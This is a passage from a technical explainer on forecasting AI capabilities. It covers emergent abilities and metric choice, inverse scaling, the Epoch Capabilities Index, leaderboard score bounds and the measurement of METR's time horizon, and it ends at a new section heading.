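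Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, scores on metrics such as exact match jump while the underlying loss or token probabilities improve smoothly. On this view, a developer should extrapolate a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer.

This accounts for some jumps, but probably not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols still jumps after the change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a continuous metric can also improve when a system has learned nothing about the task. For example, suppose a four-option test uses a Brier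 score that adds up the squared errors over all four options. A system that always puts 100% on the first option would score 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% would score 0.75. The second score is much better, although both systems ignore the question and are right a quarter of the time.

Du and colleagues think that abilities appear when training loss falls below a tipping point specific to the task, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the tipping point remains even with continuous metrics. If they are right, a forecaster who only has systems with losses above the tipping point lacks the information needed, whatever the metric. If the mirage argument is right, the information exists, but the forecaster still has to convert a smooth quantity into the score people care about. The formula $e^{-\ell L}$ makes this conversion in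 my example only because every token is equally hard. Real answers contain a few difficult tokens among many easy ones, and often can be worded in more than one acceptable way.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of AI systems and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute across a family, as a correlation where 1 means that more compute always gave a better result. They used this correlation to trace the problem through the calculation of a score.

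1. The system assigns a log-probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.
2. Taking the exponential gives a probability. The order of the systems doesn't change, so neither does a correlation based on ranks.
3. The tester divides this probability by the total for all the options on offer. Now the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions.
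4. The system gets the mark if the correct option has the largest share. This lowered the correlations again.

Most of the drop in predictability happens in step 3, when the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a small system gives the correct option a probability of 0.02, one wrong option 0.01 and the other two 0.005 each. The correct option has half of the total, so the system chooses it. A larger system, which is better at judging what a plausible answer looks like, gives the correct option 0.04, the first wrong option 0.06 and the other two 0.01 each. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2, as a scaling law would predict, but the correct option's share of the total has dropped to a third and the system now gets the question wrong.

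Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability on particular wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for incorrect choices might be possible. They also found that switching to the Brier score barely helped, because it uses the shares from step 3 and so includes the same wrong options. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these reversals, which is one reason whole benchmarks can be predictable when single questions are not.

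### Scores that fall as systems grow

Larger systems do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. Suppose the task is to finish a famous proverb with an unexpected word. A small system has barely learned the proverb and sometimes follows the instruction. A larger one has learned it well and writes the usual ending. A still larger one might be good enough at following instructions to write an unexpected word again, so accuracy would fall and then rise with size, in a U-shape.

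A developer with runs only on the left of the U would fit a falling curve and predict further decline, while one who started with larger runs would predict steady improvement. Both curves could fit their data perfectly. Lourie and colleagues describe cases like this as a structural break, where the relation behind the earlier data no longer holds. A logistic curve can't represent a U because it either only rises or only falls. A formula that lets the slope change direction can, but only if the data include some runs from beyond the turn.

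### Predicting the rest of a training run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast benchmark scores instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 runs by other researchers, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets, with scores on 66 benchmarks recorded during training. For a new run, NeuNeu receives the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

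On runs outside its training data, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that map loss to score. The curves had an advantage because Hu and colleagues supplied the true future loss instead of a predicted one. NeuNeu also did better on 13 benchmarks left out of its training in a separate test, and on a 7-billion-parameter system with a different network design from any in its training data. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended share.

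The improvement varied a lot between benchmarks. The average prediction error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, but only from 6.5 to 5.3 on BoolQ. Always guessing the average score from the training data would have given an average error of 7.0 points on BoolQ.

Most of the improvement comes from using a run's own early scores. A version of NeuNeu without token probabilities still achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The logistic curves didn't use those early scores, so the comparison doesn't test loss-based forecasting against a method with the same information. The main comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts no change in score. Many benchmark scores move slowly after the first fifth of a run, so this baseline might be hard to beat on some of them.

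The forecast is useful for deciding whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one, because it needs data from the first 20% of the run. Using the first fifth of each of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice and similar tests, so it doesn't cover the long written answers where exact-match scoring causes the most trouble.

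### Giving small systems hints

van Adrichem and colleagues attack the problem of zero scores directly by making the test easier. They tried three kinds of hint. They showed the system the first part of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger system influence each token that it chose. The hint level $H$ sets the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test. They then fitted a single formula to the scores at all hint levels:

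$$\mathrm{Acc}(c,H) = \max\big(F,\; b + (a-b)\,\sigma(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the logarithm of compute, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the capability score, $a$ and $b$ are its upper and lower limits, and $F$ is a floor for systems that can't do the test at all. The forecast for a larger system uses that system's compute, with $H$ set to zero.

The formula treats help and compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. If, to use made-up values, $\beta_1 = 2$ for each factor of ten in compute and $\beta_2 = 8$ for a full solution, then seeing half of a solution adds 4 to the sum in brackets, as does a hundredfold increase in compute. A small system shown half the solution would then score the same as one trained with a hundred times the compute and given no hint. The hinted scores can show how steep the rise is even when the scores without hints are all zero.

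Van Adrichem and colleagues' most detailed test used Delphi, a series of language models that share one training recipe, on GSM8K. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero up to $10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers used help from a stronger model as the hint, fitted the formula to runs of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, and predicted the score of a run with $10^{23}$ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest run allowed in the fit. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points.

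Across several families of systems, and with two harder tests added, the median error was 21 points with the ordinary curve and 4.3 with hints. The ordinary curve was a weak baseline because it had only two constants and ran from 0% to 100%. The main comparison left out tests on which every system already scored above zero, where a developer may not need hints. Predicting that scores would stay close to zero would also have beaten the ordinary curve on AIME with Qwen2.5, where the curve missed by 88 points.

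The method needs several training runs at each compute budget. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one instead of averaging several, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The forecasts also depend on the kind of hint. On longer extrapolations, forecasts from partial solutions and from hidden words erred in opposite directions, and averaging them was more accurate than using either alone.

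Someone also has to supply correct solutions, which is easy for school mathematics and difficult for problems that no one has solved. The thousandfold forecast has been checked against only one large run. Most of the other model families are released systems that were trained further after pretraining, so an inaccurate prediction for them could come from the formula or from a change in how the developer trained the larger models.

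## Checking one capability score across many AI systems

The invented example included a claim about rival systems, which the developer hadn't trained. Outsiders can't hold another company's text mixture or tuning fixed, and they often don't know how much compute it used. They do have published benchmark scores, but many are missing. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. One way to predict the missing scores is to give each system a single capability score.

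### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the formula from the first section, $\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$. Rearranging it gives the gap between a system's capability $C_m$ and a benchmark's difficulty $D_b$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\frac{\mathrm{score}}{1-\mathrm{score}}$$

Suppose an old system was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 30%, while a new system was tested only on a hard one and scored 70%. A third system was tested on both, scoring 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third system's capability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 27.7 points more difficult. The old system is 8.5 points below the easy benchmark, and the new one is 8.5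 above the hard one. The new system is therefore about 45 points more capable than the old one, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that the new system would score about 97% on the easy benchmark.

The comparison depends entirely on the third system. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy benchmark, and it scored 90% there instead of 80%, the estimated gap between the old and new systems would grow by 8 points. A real table has many such links. Ho and colleagues dropped every system with three or fewer benchmark scores to strengthen these links. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors across the table, plus a small penalty on large values.

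The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the same formula, which uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each constant. Epoch publishes a 90% interval with every system's score except those of the two anchor systems, because all other systems are placed relative to them. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each system, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability. Neither version uses release dates or training compute,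 so the formula can't by itself make the index rise with date or compute.

### Predicting a missing score

WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Epoch gives both a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Suppose a system has scored 59% on WeirdML and hasn't taken ARC-AGI.

1. The logarithm of $0.59/0.41$ is 0.364. Dividing by the WeirdML slope of 0.08 gives a gap of about 4.5 points, so the system's capability is about 150.
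2. On ARC-AGI, the same gap multiplied by 0.21 is 0.96, and $\sigma(0.96)$ is 72%.

The ARC-AGI prediction is sensitive to the WeirdML score because WeirdML has a shallow slope. A WeirdML score of 54% would have given an ARC-AGI prediction of 60%, and a score of 64% would have given 82%. An error of 5 points on WeirdML therefore becomes an error of 10 to 12 points in the ARC-AGI prediction. Scores on several other benchmarks would make the estimate steadier.

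Ho and colleagues tested the formula by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the scores into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. Predicting the average score every time would have given an error of about 27 points, so the capability score helps a lot with prediction. However, the rival-systems claim required predictions to be within 5 points for nine systems in ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, fewer than four predictions in ten would be that close.

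This was also a fairly easy test, because it filled gaps in a table that already contained similar systems and benchmarks. A new benchmark's difficulty is harder to estimate. When most systems score near zero on it, the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The test also doesn't show that an S-curve is the right shape, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did just as well.

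The choice of benchmarks also affects what "capability" means. If Epoch split one mathematics benchmark into two halves and entered them separately, mathematics would count for more even though no system had changed. Developers might also concentrate on the benchmarks they advertise. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once using benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score and once using benchmarks on which none had. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 units. But dividing the benchmarks at random often produced differences as large as 0.12. The result doesn't rule out a small effect, or a large one for a particular developer.

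### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed an earlier form of this idea, observational scaling laws, in 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, the method reduces each system's benchmark scores to a few numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between systems, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Within some families of systems, these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster could therefore study scaling from public results without paying for a series of training runs.

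Such a line describes only one family of systems. In Ho and colleagues' data, ten times the compute added about 0.41 units of capability in the first generation of Meta's Llama systems, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Each group had only four systems. Someone who used the Llama 2 slope for Llama 3.1 would have predicted about 1.7 times the actual gain.

### A bound on attainable scores

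Systems initially trained with the same amount of compute can also score very differently because developers then train them further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how high scores can go at a given level of compute, rather than the average score.

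Most of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with scores on six benchmarks for thousands of systems whose parameters anyone can download. The compute figure for each system covers only the original training of the base system that it was built from. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 98% quantile, the score that 98% of systems with that much compute don't exceed:

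$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $y_0$ is the lower limit, $y_0 + L$ is the upper limit, and $a$ and $\beta$ set the position and steepness of the rise. The fit uses the pinball loss to place the curve near the top of the data. This loss gives a result one point above the curve 49 times the penalty of a result one point below it, so the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the systems lie above the curve.

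A curve through the highest scores would be too easy to distort. One system built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, while the next best system with the same base model scored 36%. The highest score also tends to rise as people submit more systems, even if their methods haven't improved.

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted the bound on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The table shows the results and the bounds they estimated at $10^{24}$ FLOP from all four periods combined.

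| Benchmark | What it tests | Bound at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Coverage in the following period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Within 2 points of 98% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within 2 points of 98% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Within 2 points of 98% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 56% | Within 2 points of 98% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Somewhat too low on the earliest split |
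| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Too low, especially on the earliest split |

A coverage error within 2 points means that between 0% and 4% of the newer systems exceeded the bound, when the target was 2%. This is a weak test, because a useless bound of 100% at every level of compute would always have a coverage error of exactly 2 points. The S-curve's average absolute error, over all six benchmarks and three splits, was 2.2 points.

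The pinball loss is a better test because it also penalises a bound for being too high. On the later periods, the S-curve's loss was 0.0049, about a fifth lower than the 0.0062 for a constant bound that ignored compute. If the average system scored 35%, the useless bound of 100% would have a loss of about 0.013. Compute therefore helps predict the top scores, but its fairly small advantage over the constant bound suggests that much of the S-curve's success comes from top scores not changing much between periods.

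Zhang and colleagues also tested each bound only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. Their results support using a bound a few months later for systems within the range of sizes it was fitted to, but not for larger ones. Many of the systems also share a base model. In the last period, 197 were built on Llama 3 8B and 185 on Qwen2.5 14B, and all systems built on the same base have the same compute figure.

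A further check used about 2,400 systems released between April 2024 and March 2026 that weren't on the leaderboard. The old bounds mostly stayed above the best new scores, even for systems released after the leaderboard closed. This is encouraging, but a bound that was much too high would also have passed. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the bound rose mostly for systems with a lot of compute.

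Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of that change with a separate formula for the 98% quantile, based on the number of parameters and the release date. For a system with 13 billion parameters, the bound on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and the bound on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. An evaluator who used an early bound to exempt small systems from mathematics tests would have missed some very capable ones. The bound of 54% in the table could go out of date in the same way, so anyone who uses it should check how many recent systems have exceeded it.

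### When higher scores go with worse forecasts

ECI's formula assumes that more capable systems do better on every benchmark. The current version allows only positive slopes, so if scores on a task fall as capability rises, the decline can appear only as noise around a nearly flat curve.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found tasks of this kind in forecasting. They gave AI systems with ECI scores from 114 to 155 the first part of a series of numbers and asked them to forecast later values as a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They scored each forecast by its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is in effect the sum of the Brier scores for predicting whether the result will fall below each possible value. The table shows the rank correlation between ECI and forecasting accuracy. A negative number means that systems with higher ECI tended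 to forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation of ECI with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a similar fall | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US house prices from December 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation, 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 |
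| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The two simulations help explain the pattern. More capable systems recognised exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their predicted range. When growth stopped, the actual value was far below that range, so the scoring penalty was very large. On the linear series, the same mistake led to a much smaller penalty, and the more capable systems forecast better overall.

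The measles result is the best evidence that this matters outside simulations. Merrill and colleagues chose the house-price and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken, but for measles they used all 1,339 series from suitable seasons between 1928 and 1962. The relation is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03. CRPS also measures errors in the original units, so a few huge overshoots can greatly affect a system's average.

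The choice of scoring method can reverse the relation between ECI and forecast quality. Suppose two systems both give an 80% chance that cases will exceed 100, and the result is 60. They get the same Brier score on that question, even if one system's range goes up to 1,000 cases and the other's to a million. In Merrill and colleagues' first test, which used a strategy game, systems with higher ECI did worse on long-range questions about amounts but better on yes-or-no questions. When Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the systems' numerical forecasts, higher ECI again went with better scores, the opposite of the result with CRPS.

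Changing the prompt sometimes reversed the correlation too. When the prompt told the systems which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting and when the series began, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation, although the systems identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. An evaluator therefore can't use ECI to choose a system for a forecast, and has to test the candidates on similar series with the same prompt and scoring.

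Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a different gap between two apparently related skills. They wrote questions about 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested six AI systems, each on results published after its training data ended. In one set of questions, the systems had to pick which of four methods would lead to an advance, and in another they had to predict whether a described advance would happen by a certain date.

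Accuracy on the questions about methods ranged from 43% for Llama 3.3 to 79% for GPT-5.4, compared with 25% for guessing. All six systems scored between 45% and 53% on whether the advance would happen, with GPT-5.4 at 49%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Wu and colleagues didn't use ECI, but an index built from questions like the first set would put GPT-5.4 far ahead and wouldn't help predict scores on the second set. Letting the systems search for earlier research improved their forecasts but didn't close the gap.

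These results don't rule out forecasting by more capable systems. All six systems scored close to chance on the second set, so we can't tell from their scores where an improvement might begin. Also, some of the false statements were altered versions of real findings, which may be harder to judge than ordinary questions about scientific progress.

### Adding a second dimension

Epoch AI's Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a second dimension in much the same table of benchmark scores. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two numbers accounted for most of the differences between systems. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because systems that scored high on it were good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a combination common among Anthropic's Claude systems.

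A second number would let the formula predict different strengths for two systems with the same overall capability:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b) + \gamma_b S_m\big)$$

$S_m$ is the system's specialisation, and $\gamma_b$ is how much that specialisation helps or hurts on benchmark $b$. Suppose, with invented values, that two systems have a capability of 150 and a coding benchmark has a difficulty of 150. The original formula gives both systems 50%. If their specialisations are +1 and −1 and $\gamma_b$ is 0.5, the new formula gives them 62% and 38%. On an equally difficult vision benchmark with $\gamma_b = -0.5$, the scores would be reversed.

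A second dimension could correct some known errors. On GeoBench, which tests whether a system can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini systems did better than expected from the single number, and several Claude systems did worse. But adding a dimension would raise the number of constants to estimate from 253 to about 470, using the same 1,324 scores. Systems have about seven scores each on average, and a system tested mainly on mathematics would give little information about its specialisation. Ho and colleagues left this version to future work, so there is no evidence yet from held-out scores that it predicts missing scores better.

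Zhang and colleagues found that three components accounted for about 95% of the variation in their leaderboard data, but only the first component's bound clearly rose with training compute. Training compute may therefore help predict how capable a system will be overall, but not which subjects it will be best at.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate only the systems' capabilities. Every index uses the same two anchors, so GPT-5 always scores 150. A system that scores 155 in coding and 145 in mathematics is ahead of GPT-5 in coding and behind it in mathematics, but it isn't necessarily better at coding than at mathematics in any absolute sense.

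### Converting the index into a time horizon

An ECI score doesn't directly describe what work a system can do, so forecasters often convert it into METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives the same rule for the 80% horizon (the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time) and says that it held among the systems METR had measured.

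Ho and colleagues fitted a similar relation. They had both measures for roughly 26 systems, fitted a line to a random 60% of them and used the rest as a check. With the horizon $H$ in minutes and capability on their original scale, the result was

$$H = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, since $\ln 2 / 3.69 \approx 0.19$. The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 or 0.68 of these units, depending on which of that Claude model's two releases is the anchor. A doubling therefore takes about 4.5 or 5.5 index points, close to the rule. The same rule works for both the 50% and 80% horizons only if the ratio between them stays constant as systems improve.

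The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. The check is weak because the systems left out came from the same period as those in the fit. Both measures also rose with release date, and almost any two measures that improve over time will be correlated. Comparing systems released within a few months of each other would better test whether the score predicts the horizon.

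People have used the relation on newer systems and with a different index. Anthropic publishes its own version of ECI, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting read the scores off a chart and used them to predict horizons for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used the same index to estimate that the most powerful systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is at least ten times the horizon that Ho and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-5.

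Such an estimate assumes that the relation stays a straight line at horizons much longer than those in the fit. It also assumes that 5 points on Anthropic's index mean the same as 5 points on Epoch's, although the benchmarks differ, and that newer systems have the same balance of skills as older ones. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a developer that focuses on coding could lengthen its system's horizon by more than the index predicts. A developer that focuses on vision could raise its system's index score with little effect on the horizon.

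Small errors in the rule grow quickly above the range of the fit. At 5 points per doubling, a system 15 points above that range would have a horizon 8 times as long as a system at the top of it. If a doubling really takes 4 points, the horizon would be about 13 times as long, and if it takes 6, less than 6 times as long.

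## Checking the time horizon as a measurement

Forecasters who convert a capability index into a time horizon are using one model to predict the output of another. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results of many thousands of runs and reading the horizon off that curve. The estimate depends on how long people took to do the tasks, what shape of curve METR chose, and how many tasks lie near the point on the curve where METR reads the horizon. For one system released in 2026, a single scoring decision moved the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

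### From tasks to a horizon

From January to November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the longest, which is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. METR estimates the time horizon in four steps.

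1. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three engineers finish in 2, 3 and 6 hours and a fourth fails, the human time is $\sqrt[3]{2 \times 3 \times 6} \approx 3.3$ hours. For 29% of the tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian report, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
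2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually eight, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a pass or a fail. The time that the AI system takes doesn't matter.
3. For each AI system, METR fits an S-curve that relates the chance of passing to the logarithm of the human time. A task from a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task with no relatives, so the whole family counts as much as four separate tasks.
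4. METR reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the curve as

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. Setting $p$ to 80% gives a horizon of $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Take $h = 720$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$, which are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

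| Human time of the task | Predicted chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. With the same $h$ but a steepness of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours 47 minutes, so two systems with equal 50% horizons can differ greatly in reliability. The hours measure how long the tasks take humans. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for 12 hours, which METR (2026) lists as a common misreading in a note on the limits of the measure.

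METR estimates the uncertainty in the time horizon by randomly resampling the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs, and refitting the curve each time. This accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact when fitting the curve.

### Errors in the human times

Those mistakes are large. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of the times were within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, as far as that can be known. Where METR had both an expert's estimate and measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks depend most on estimates. The January suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and only 5 of them have measured human times (METR, 2026).

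Random errors in recorded task times bias the horizons of the strongest systems upwards, even though the errors go in both directions. Suppose that several tasks all take 8 hours and METR records some of them as 16. An AI system that passes half of these tasks will appear to pass half of the 16-hour tasks. In the middle of the suite, harder tasks with times recorded too low would offset this, but there are few harder tasks near the top.

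METR tried to undo the bias with SIMEX, a method that involves adding extra random error to the human times, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The correction is very rough. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, some simulated horizons didn't change and others rose by 150%. In a cruder check, METR treated every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent systems' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

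Leaving out failed human attempts shifts the horizons in the other direction. If one engineer finishes a task in 4 hours while three others work on it for longer and give up, METR records 4 hours, although the task is harder than one that all four finish in that time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the failures and finds horizons 28% to 47% higher. It also finds that ordinary uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all the tasks would have a much larger effect. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would shift every horizon by the same factor of 2.3, which would hardly affect comparisons between systems or the doubling time.

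ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias, a difference in skill between the engineers. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times would be too short for those tasks and about right for the easy ones. That would distort both the individual time horizons and the comparison between weak and strong systems.

### Letting the curve bend

Even with perfect human times, METR's formula makes the strong assumption that each doubling of the human time lowers a system's log-odds of passing by the same amount, whether the task grows from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 26 AI systems.

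Their baseline was a version of METR's formula in which every system has the same steepness. METR had already found that this version predicts new tasks better than estimating a separate steepness for each system. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve that the data could shape:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI system $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. All 26 systems share the same $f$, which is a spline (several short polynomial pieces joined smoothly) that can never slope downwards. METR had tried splines before without success, but it had fitted a separate one to each system, which gave each spline much less data.

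A second version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around $f$, and lets tasks in the same family be unusually hard or easy together. It also lets a system's runs on the same task be correlated. If the eight or so runs of a system on each task were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. Running a system eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

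For the held-out test, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Splitting by family keeps near-copies of a held-out task out of the fit. They scored the predictions in four ways, using the logarithmic penalty, the Brier score, and a separate score for each of the 50% and 80% horizons. The horizon scores count only whether a task lies on the correct side of the horizon. The 80% score penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the horizon four times as much as a success on a longer one, and the 50% score penalizes the two equally. They calculated each score with three weightings of the tasks and families, making 12 scores in all.

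Both versions of the spline beat the baseline on all 12 scores. This is good evidence that the straight line is wrong somewhere, but it's weaker than 12 independent results would be, because every score uses the same held-out runs. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

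This is because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time (see the first section). Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction moved some of the GPT-4-era horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide, so the correction has little effect on the estimates that attract attention today.

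### Two diagnostic plots

The flat stretch matters for construct validity, which is whether a number measures what people think it measures. Nguyen and Fithian give five conditions that a horizon should meet. They assume three of them: that the tasks represent real work, that one ability and one difficulty describe each encounter well enough, and that human time is accurate and has a consistent meaning. The other two are predictiveness, which means that human time must help predict whether AI systems will pass, and comparability, which means that multiplying the horizon by a given factor must always mean the same gain. Each of the two plots they propose helps check both of these conditions.

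The first plot shows each task's human time and estimated difficulty for AI systems, along with the fitted conversion curve. A dashed line shows how steep the curve would be if human time explained half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite as a whole does well against this line, but the curve is much flatter between 2 and 30 minutes. Two tasks in that range can differ greatly in difficulty, and their human times don't indicate which is harder. The change in slope is also a sign of poor comparability.

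The second plot has a line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing each system's chance of passing a task of that length against its release date. The lines should be well apart if the time a task takes humans predicts success, and the gaps between them should be similar if multiplying the horizon by a given factor always means the same gain. In METR's data, the lines for 4 minutes and 15 minutes are close together, so a system whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has improved only slightly at tasks of any length.

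Evaluators can use both plots to avoid relying on horizons where they don't work. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, it found that the time humans needed had little relation to whether AI systems succeeded. The method would still produce a horizon in minutes from such tasks, so evaluators couldn't detect the problem from the horizon alone.

### An ability score in minutes

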